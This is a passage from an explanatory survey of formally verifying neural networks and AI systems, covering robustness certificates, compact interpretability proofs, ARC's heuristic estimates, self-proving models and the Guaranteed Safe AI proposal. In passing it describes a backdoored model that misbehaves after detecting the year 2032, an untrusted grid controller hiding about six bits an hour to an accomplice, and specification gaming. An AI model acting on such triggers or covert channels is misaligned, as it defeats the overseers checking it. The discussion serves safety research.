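At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The right-hand bound is also −1, but the left-hand bound is 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two bounds swap values. A leading earlier method always used the same bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, take the smaller of the two. Since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), a verifier can do this with its existing methods for ReLUs. Taking the smaller value tightened the bounds on most of 1,400 test problems. The models were small sentiment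 classifiers, including TinyBERT, and Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with much larger models. They report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a transformer with 124 million parameters, GPT-2 small. On a version with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41 per cent of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks and random sampling had found no violation in 91 per cent of cases, so the property may well hold in many of those left uncertified.

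These certificates are weaker than proofs because, beyond the first layer, the method estimates part of its approximation error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Another version has a fully proved limit on that error, but the limit is much looser.

### Randomized smoothing

A different approach avoids analysing the network's layers. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each colour value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. Suppose the most common label has probability at least p and every other label has probability at most q. Then no change to the image smaller than

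R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.84 and q = 0.16, R is about 0.5.

The formula is a theorem, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so users estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, they can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to 1.91. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free testing, but it works better here because the user chooses the noise, so the test conditions match the theorem's assumptions exactly.

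Smoothing works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. That radius allows an attacker to change one colour value by half its range. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input, each can change by only about a third of a brightness step. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is slower than the original network and has to work from noisy images.

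### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example. *Certified training* also uses interval bounds to calculate an upper limit on the error over the region around each example, and reduces that limit. This pushes the network towards weights for which simple bounds are tight.

The cost is lower accuracy. These are Ladner and colleagues' figures for some of the best such networks:

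| Images and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten kinds of object, and good networks without certified training label well over 95 per cent of its images correctly. At a radius of 8/255, a change people would barely notice, certified training lowers accuracy by about 40 percentage points and still leaves almost two thirds of the images without a certificate.

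Some certificates are missing because of the verifier's limits. On a wider network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 14 per cent of the images, compared with 7 per cent for the network in the table. The wider network's certified accuracy is lower, at 60.3 per cent, but could turn out to be higher if someone settled the remaining cases.

### Controllers and their certificates

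A network that steers a vehicle affects its own future inputs, so a proof about a single output is not enough. Engineers need to know where the whole system will go. Let F(x) be the state that follows state x when the controller acts. A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target

A Lyapunov function resembles the termination measure of a loop, except that the system may approach its target without ever reaching it. Suppose a controller halves a cart's distance from a mark at every step, so a cart at position x relative to the mark moves to F(x) = x/2. The two-neuron network from earlier, which computes |x|, is a Lyapunov function for this system because |x/2| < |x| unless x is 0.

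A *barrier certificate* proves safety instead. It is a function B that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. If B(x) ≤ 0 always implies B(F(x)) ≤ 0, the system can never reach an unsafe state. The condition B(x) ≤ 0 is an invariant, and it can define the recoverable set that a Simplex monitor needs.

For complicated systems, engineers train a second network to learn V or B by satisfying the conditions at many sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a violation. If it finds one, the engineers can add that state to the training data and try again. As with AI-written proofs, people need to trust only the final check.

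VNN-COMP includes 80 problems of this kind for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and whose state is described by six numbers. The two leading tools solved them all, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. On another benchmark, of safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, they proved 6 of 12 and refuted the rest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an improvement to α,β-CROWN that discards the parts of a piece that can't contain a violation. This cut the time for checking Lyapunov functions by more than half.

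The small number of state variables is a limitation, because the number of pieces to check can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of states does in model checking. The proofs also depend on F, which in the drone benchmark is a small network that approximates the drone's equations of motion. They don't cover any difference between the network and the equations, or between the equations and a real drone. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found that scaling to large models and limited real-world testing were persistent problems across the field.

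### How far this is from frontier models

The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16. Memory is one obstacle to verifying them, because a standard verifier has to fit both the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on one accelerator. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt techniques from model training to spread both over several accelerators. More memory doesn't tighten the bounds, though, and small errors in one layer's bounds grow as they pass through the next. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, check language models one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle a whole model.

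Even for small networks, rounding can make a proof disagree with the running program. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, so the two can differ when a network's two highest scores are almost equal. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the judges ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. They did not penalize a tool for a counterexample that failed by up to 0.0001, but they did not count it as evidence against another tool's proof.

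Engineers can close this gap by proving that the winning score leads by more than twice the limit on rounding error, the same margin that guarantees a language model's choice of word. Such a proof is practical for a small network using 32-bit arithmetic, but for a language model with many layers and 16-bit numbers, the limit could easily exceed any margin.

Faster verifiers and better error limits would reduce both problems, but they wouldn't supply properties worth proving. For images, engineers can sometimes describe the region with another network. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a generator that turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle on the road. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. This is much closer to what a driver cares about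 than a change of 1/255 in each colour value, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce.

Text is more difficult. To prove that a chatbot never helps anyone make a weapon, someone would have to define the set of all prompts that ask for such help and the set of all answers that provide it. For sentence classifiers, the competition uses a rough substitute. A language model turns each sentence and some paraphrases of it into lists of numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains all the lists. The box can miss paraphrases that nobody thought of, it includes points that match no sentence, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. Even so, the classifiers failed on 61 per cent of the boxes.

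Zhang and colleagues use even smaller regions. Their most common radii are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest single-token change (a token is the unit of text that a model reads), so the regions contain no text other than the original. Larger regions can include texts that change the model's output. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21 per cent of cases. No verifier could prove robustness in those cases, because the property is false. Robustness to such changes may not even be desirable, since a different word can properly lead to a different continuation.

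## Using a model's internal structure to prove how well it performs

A proof of local robustness covers one input and those close to it. Users usually care more about performance on a whole task, such as how often a model gives the right answer over all the inputs it could receive.

One way to prove how well a model performs a small task is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. The result is exact, but the proof is extremely long because it includes every run. Anyone can prove that a model is right at least 0 per cent of the time without looking at it, but that proof, though very short, is worthless. Some researchers look for proofs between these extremes by using *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out from a network's weights what method it uses.

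### Picking the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models got 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

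The models all use much the same method. They give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. They then copy each number to the output in proportion to its attention. If the input is 50, 48, 47 and 20, the number 50 gets about 90 per cent of the attention, so the model outputs 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Each proof combines a procedure that calculates a number from a model's weights with a theorem that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the procedure on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. Nearly all of the proof's length is in this calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure length by how many arithmetic operations it takes.

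One procedure uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose a model picks 50 for every input that ends in 40, includes 50 and otherwise contains only 20s, 40s and 50s. Suppose it also does so when 35s replace the 20s. It must then pick 50 for the input 20, 35, 50, 40, because the result for a mixture lies between the results for the simpler inputs. The procedure therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

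Shorter proofs avoid listing even those. They look at the network's components separately and assume the worst case for each:

| What the proof checks | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Worst cases by component, allowing for a shared cause | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
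| Worst cases by component, without allowing for it | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The third and fourth rows differ in how they handle components that cancel each other. Suppose one component adds 10 to a score when the last number is large, and another subtracts 10 in the same case. Their total is always 0, but adding their separate worst cases gives −10. Gross and colleagues moved the shared part from one component to the other before taking the worst cases. This doubled the accuracy they could prove without making the proof noticeably longer.

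The last column counts the values that the explanation doesn't supply and that someone still has to get by running or measuring the model. With no explanation, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or about a billion values. The shorter proofs leave far fewer, so they rely on a better understanding of the model. The explanation's accuracy also affects the bound. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and they gave higher bounds for the models in which this was closer to the truth.

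The savings in computation grow with the size of the task. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the procedure in the second row proved an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

But a bound on average accuracy does little to rule out rare failures. A model can meet a bound of 95.3 per cent and still give almost 800,000 wrong answers, and a model that someone had sabotaged to fail on a few chosen inputs could easily meet the same bound.

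### Noise without structure

Attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. In these models, one strong pattern dominates the product, and the rest looks like noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the small errors mostly cancelled in the real model. But a proof has to allow for the possibility that the errors all add up, which made the limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the resulting accuracy bound useless.

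The same thing happens with simple sums. If 10,000 independent errors are each 0.01 up or down, their total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. Multiplying out the matrices in full could rule out the worst case, but the proof was supposed to avoid that long calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability tools alone won't remove the obstacle.

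Another difficulty is that people had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate them with a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity at many layers using a single set of features. If εₗ is the limit on the description's error at layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δₗ is the new error it adds. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start could grow about a thousandfold.

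This gave a useful bound for a single layer of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the features' total effect on a neuron. Penalising such overlaps during the crosscoder's training raised that share to 80 per cent but made the crosscoder's descriptions about 20 per cent less accurate.

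Useful bounds for whole models therefore still come from toy networks. These include the models that pick the largest number and networks trained on group operations, such as adding hours on a clock. For the group-operation networks, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity. This is probably their best use for now, and Gross and colleagues describe the approach as a measure of understanding, not a solution to the problem of scale.

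### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could consider the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has worked on this idea since *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). That paper discusses *heuristic arguments*, which treat two quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related.

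Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is, both would be prime for about one n in 191. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and changes the estimate to one in 95. Allowing for divisibility by 3 gives one in 127, and allowing for all the other primes gives about one in 145. The estimate is very accurate in practice, yet nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

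The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that never assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses an example from number theory. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 600 score +1 and 400 score −1. Sampling would put the overall average at 0.2. Someone making a heuristic argument would presume that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another, so they would use the results only for the 1,000 numbers checked and count the rest as zero on average. Their estimate would be 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002.

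This caution is useful when a model behaves well only during testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Samples of today's inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, but an analysis of the weights might. But a heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee. ARC acknowledges that if a presumption of independence is false, the estimate can be terrible until someone finds the argument that corrects it.

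*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output on random inputs without running the network. For example, if a single neuron's input z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is roughly normal too. The algorithm passes means, variances and correlations from layer to layer, along with further statistics that describe how far the distribution is from normal.

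For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional only to n/ε² if ε is small enough, the number of layers is fixed, and the neurons use polynomials instead of ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 330,000 weights, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

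The algorithm did even better on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the computation needed for N samples, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability of 1/(100N) to within 30 per cent. N samples would usually contain no such event. In practice, though, the algorithm often takes longer than sampling because nobody has optimised it for real hardware.

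All of these networks had random weights. Training creates patterns that the algorithm doesn't track, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record them as they form and pass them to the algorithm as "advice". Looking only at the finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing except its outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. But ARC also released trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as unsolved puzzles in *AlgZoo*.

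Network depth is also a problem. ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a contest for better methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The second phase, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, still with random weights, and had a deadline of 17 October 2026.

ARC's executive director estimates in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. The plan assumes that everything a network does has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director considers the first assumption very likely to be true and the second less than 50 per cent likely. Results on random networks are weak evidence for the second, because such networks haven't learned anything that needs explaining.

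*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that an explanation has to cover any hidden plan to deceive people, even though the plan doesn't affect the model's performance in training. It is unclear how a search for explanations would cover the plan without also covering every other detail that doesn't affect that performance.

### Models that prove each answer

Even a user who knows a model's average accuracy exactly can't tell from it whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to prove that each answer is correct to a *verifier*, a fairly simple program that people write and analyse in advance.

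Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the model also has to supply two whole numbers, such as −1 and 3, for which

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. No proof exists for a wrong answer. For example, 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30, and 3 fails because any sum of integer multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6, so it can't equal 3.

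Some proofs require the verifier to question the model. Suppose a model outputs the claim that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it was. A powerful enough model can always answer correctly if the networks are different. If they are the same, the shuffled network could equally have come from either, so the model can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

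The general requirement, called *soundness*, is that for every input and every wrong answer,

Pr(the verifier accepts) ≤ s

whatever the model does, where s is a small number that people have proved in advance. Soundness holds even if the model has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code. It also doesn't depend on typical inputs, unlike a bound on average accuracy.

The model may fail to prove a right answer. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000. After training on examples of valid proofs, it gave the right answer 98.8 per cent of the time but proved it only 60.3 per cent of the time. Rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted its proof raised the proof rate to 78.3 per cent. Training on proofs that included intermediate steps produced the highest proof rate, 96 per cent. When a proof fails, the user knows not to rely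 on the answer, though it may still be right.

In principle, such verifiers exist for a wide range of problems, including any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But the prover may need an impractical amount of time. Some questions, such as whether medical advice is good, also have no exact definition of a right answer. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task.

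An AI that writes proofs in Lean fits the same definition, with Lean's proof checker as the verifier. A language model doesn't qualify as the verifier, because nobody has proved a limit on how often it accepts wrong answers. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that a language model verifier may miss flawed arguments or reject good ones when a question is near the limit of its ability.

### Guarantees, costs and model sizes

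| | Compact proofs | Heuristic estimates | Self-proving models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | One model's average accuracy is at least a stated figure | None for a particular network, only a small average error over random ones | The verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability |
| Main cost | Understanding each model in detail | Finding the patterns that training creates | A verifier for each task, and a proof with each answer |
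| Largest models so far | Toy networks, or one layer of a model with 33 million parameters | About 330,000 random weights in the main experiments | 6.3 million parameters in the experiment, with no limit in principle |

Of the three approaches, only self-proving models can already work with frontier models, because the verifier doesn't use the weights. For the same reason, the verifier can't detect anything else the model does. An agent could prove that every answer it gives about common divisors is correct and still delete the user's files. Compact proofs and heuristic estimates could in principle cover such behaviour, if someone could specify it.

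## Proving that an AI system's effects are safe

To prove that an AI system's effects are safe, someone has to describe mathematically how its outputs change the world and which changes are acceptable. A proof about the outputs alone cannot show whether deleting a file does harm, because that depends on who needs the file. The same is true of medical advice or a command to a power station.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to do this. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their proposal, a guaranteed safe system comes with three things:

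- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

This has the same system, environment and property as ordinary verification, but the environment includes everything the AI could affect that matters for safety. Where the world model can't be exact, it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk the specification allows.

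### From proposal to approval: a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggests balancing electricity grids as one use. In a made-up example far simpler than a real grid, a town gets its electricity from two power lines that can carry 100 megawatts each and a gas plant that can produce up to 120. Every hour an AI proposes how much the plant should produce, and the lines supply the rest.

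In the world model, demand over the next hour can be anything from 130 to 150 megawatts. The model assigns no probabilities to the values in this range, so a proof has to hold for all of them. The lines and the plant fail independently, each with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The specification requires the probability of a blackout to be at most one in a million.

The AI first proposes 40 megawatts. If demand is 150 megawatts, the two lines have to carry the remaining 110, and if one fails, the other can't carry that much alone. The probability of this could be about 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the limit. The verifier rejects the proposal and returns this case as a counterexample.

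The AI then proposes 55 megawatts, with a proof. Even if demand is 150:

- If nothing fails, the lines carry 95 megawatts out of a possible 200.
- If one line fails, the other carries 95 out of 100.
- If the plant fails, the lines carry 150 out of 200.

A blackout therefore requires at least two failures. Each of the three possible pairs fails together with a probability of at most 1 in 100 million, so the probability of a blackout is at most 3 in 100 million. The verifier approves the proposal, and the plant receives its new setting.

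Dalrymple calls this kind of safeguard a *gatekeeper*. It doesn't matter how the AI arrived at 55, so the AI could be a huge model that nobody understands or trusts. If no proposal passes in time, a simple backup controller can take over, as in the Simplex design.

An untrusted model could still hide messages in safe proposals. Any whole number from 50 to 120 would pass, so the model's choice of number could carry about six bits an hour to an accomplice. Operators could prevent this by asking for the lowest safe setting, with a proof that no lower setting is safe. The model could then only give that answer or decline.

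Dalrymple also wanted to prove, before deployment, that a trained controller is safe. For every starting condition C in some large set, the proof would show that

P(the system does something unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p

This limit has to hold for each starting condition separately, whereas an ordinary evaluation estimates an average over sample questions. But proving the limit requires reasoning about the controller's weights, so it involves all the difficulties of verifying neural networks.

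Specifications can also be more general than a limit on blackouts. One of Dalrymple's examples is

P(someone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI did nothing) < 1 in 10,000

The comparison avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but its result depends on what "nothing" means. If the town would have a short blackout without the AI, the AI could cause a much longer one without breaking this rule, because both would harm the same people.

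### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
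| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests based on templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Fuzzing that adapts to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
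| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Level 6, with fuzzing aimed at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

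The levels are not comparable across columns. If experts had audited its world model, the grid example would be at level 3 for the model, level 3 for the specification and level 10 for the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee from the verifier. For formal proofs they think level 9 is enough, because people only have to understand the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long. A system can mix levels, with exact models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it.

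The specification is hard to get right because an AI that searches for acceptable proposals may find ones that satisfy the wording but not the purpose. Suppose the town's rule counts only complete power outages. An AI could avoid these by letting the voltage fall so low that appliances stop working. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, and warn that the better an AI is at planning, the more accurate the specification needs to be.

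### The chance that the world model is wrong

A proof limits the probability of harm only inside the world model. For the real world, the limit is

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | model right) + P(model wrong)

Suppose the verifier proves a limit of one in a million on the probability of harm, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall probability of harm is then at most 1.0001 per cent. Proving a limit of one in a billion instead would hardly change this overall limit, but reducing the chance of a model error to 0.1 per cent would make it almost ten times lower.

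The 1 per cent is an upper limit, and the actual risk may be lower because a wrong model can still lead to safe decisions. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in 100, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000, but the one-in-100 figure would also need evidence.

The most doubtful assumption in the grid example is that failures are independent. If the two lines share the same pylons, one storm can bring both down. If the chance of such a storm in a given hour is 1 in 10,000, a blackout is over 3,000 times as likely as the proof allows. Every step of the proof is still valid. The mistake is the same as assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

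The risk from model errors also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a verifier proves a system safe for n steps, using a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the system is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is 99.98 per cent for a day but only about 92 per cent for a year. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This helps if new data have exposed errors in the model by then. Otherwise, 365 one-day approvals carry the same total risk as one approval for a year.

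Testing can't easily show that ε is small. If operators compare the model with the real grid every hour for a year and never find a mismatch, they can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about 1 in 2,900. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about 340 years. The same arithmetic makes it impossible to test flight software thoroughly enough. Engineers have far better evidence for some models, such as the laws of electric circuits, because people have tested them in many other systems. They have less for models of storm damage or human behaviour.

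Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong. If demand in the town rose above 150 megawatts, for example, the monitor would switch to the backup controller. This works for errors that develop slowly, but the monitor may have no time to react when both lines fall at once.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who both later co-authored the paper, went further and argued that provably safe systems are the only way to control artificial general intelligence. Omohundro reasons that a complex system without a safety proof very probably has flaws, and that a powerful enough AI will find and exploit them.

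Their world model would consist of simplifications proved to follow from the laws of physics. Physics is unfinished, but its best theories appear to be completely accurate under ordinary conditions, so the proof would also have to show that the system never leaves those conditions. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation this would require. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building the model in layers, as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

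The hardware would need proofs too, because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build larger systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. They would also replace neural networks with ordinary programs where possible, by having AI write the programs or by extracting the algorithm a network has learned.

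Some of their examples are much more modest, such as AI chips that work only in one region or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if someone opens them. These could be useful even if nobody ever derives a world model from physics. But starting from physics still requires assumptions. Omohundro accepts that a proof against physical attacks needs a model of the device and of what the attacker can do. For example, a proof that a sensor detects drilling doesn't cover X-ray attacks unless the model includes X-rays.

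### Is a good enough world model feasible?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model physically and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough for a proof. For example, scientists might have to simulate a whole human body down to its molecules to predict whether a new virus is dangerous.

Supporters reply that a model can be sound without being precise. In the grid example, the proof needs to know only that total demand won't exceed 150 megawatts, not which kettles people will switch on. Starting conditions can be ranges too. Similarly, a proof that a virus can't infect people might need only a model of how its proteins interact with the surface of human cells, not of the whole body. Requiring such a proof would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

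This answers the objection about precision, but a sound model may still be too cautious to use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers it absurd to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Suppose the town has 50,000 homes that can each draw up to 15 kilowatts. Demand certainly can't exceed 750 megawatts, but the lines can carry only 200 if the plant fails, so the verifier would have to refuse every proposal even if the upper limit on demand were 210. To get that limit down to 150, engineers have to make a reasonable but statistical assumption about human behaviour, that people won't all switch everything on at once.

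Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. The first is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weak because the AI's own model may be impossible for people to read and audit, and because an AI can also do great harm through a plan that goes wrong.

Their second reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and with a world model these are at least written down, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. A sceptic could point out that people then have to ask whether the world model and the specification are right, instead of whether the AI is safe. That change is worthwhile if the new question is easier. Finding out how much a power line can carry is much easier than predicting what a large neural network will do, but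 checking a model of the human body may be just as hard as checking the AI itself.

Omohundro answers that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that keep their circuits within conditions where simple models work. Engineers could build a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences a biosafety board has approved. The proof would then have to show that the machine makes nothing else, but it wouldn't have to predict the effects of any virus. People would still make the difficult judgement about biology. This is the best reply to Dickson, though it works only where people can accept the restriction. A researcher who needs a new sequence would have to wait for the board.

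### Disputes over what was proposed

Some objections concern what the proposal involves. Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can reason mathematically about the weights of a large model. Supporters largely agree, but point out that a gatekeeper checks the model's proposals, not its weights. That answers the objection well in the grid example. But Dalrymple's 2024 plan also included turning a frontier model into a controller that a verifier could check, so the objection had some basis in the plan.

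Another dispute is over the word "guaranteed". Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring systems while they run, but says monitors would be pointless with a real guarantee. The paper's definition, however, allows bounds on probability that hold relative to a world model, and a monitor checks whether that model still fits. The confusion is understandable, because the name suggests more certainty than the definition requires. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend combining their approach with testing and other methods.

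Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful AI in general to argue that it is important. Supporters concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommend it for uses such as power grids and supply chains. They hope that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage.

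The complaint is fair to the paper, whose examples vary widely in difficulty. One is translating C into Rust, where the original program largely supplies the specification. Others are a household robot that never harms anyone, a medical adviser whose world model describes the human body, and an AI that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems. Progress on translating C into Rust would be little evidence that the others are possible.

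### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

A working demonstration would do more to settle the question of feasibility than further argument. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to produce one, with Dalrymple as programme director and a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple's plan had three parts:

- *Scaffolding*: a common language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to store and check them.
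- *Machine learning*: AI that helps experts write world models, searches for proofs and trains controllers that can pass verification.
- *Applications*: demonstrations in areas such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials.

The AI that searched for proofs could far exceed human ability, because a proof checker would catch its mistakes. Only people can catch mistakes in a world model, so the AI that helped write those models would have roughly human ability at most. The first applications had to be systems that scientists already understood and could measure and predict, which excluded most of the cases that worry Dickson.

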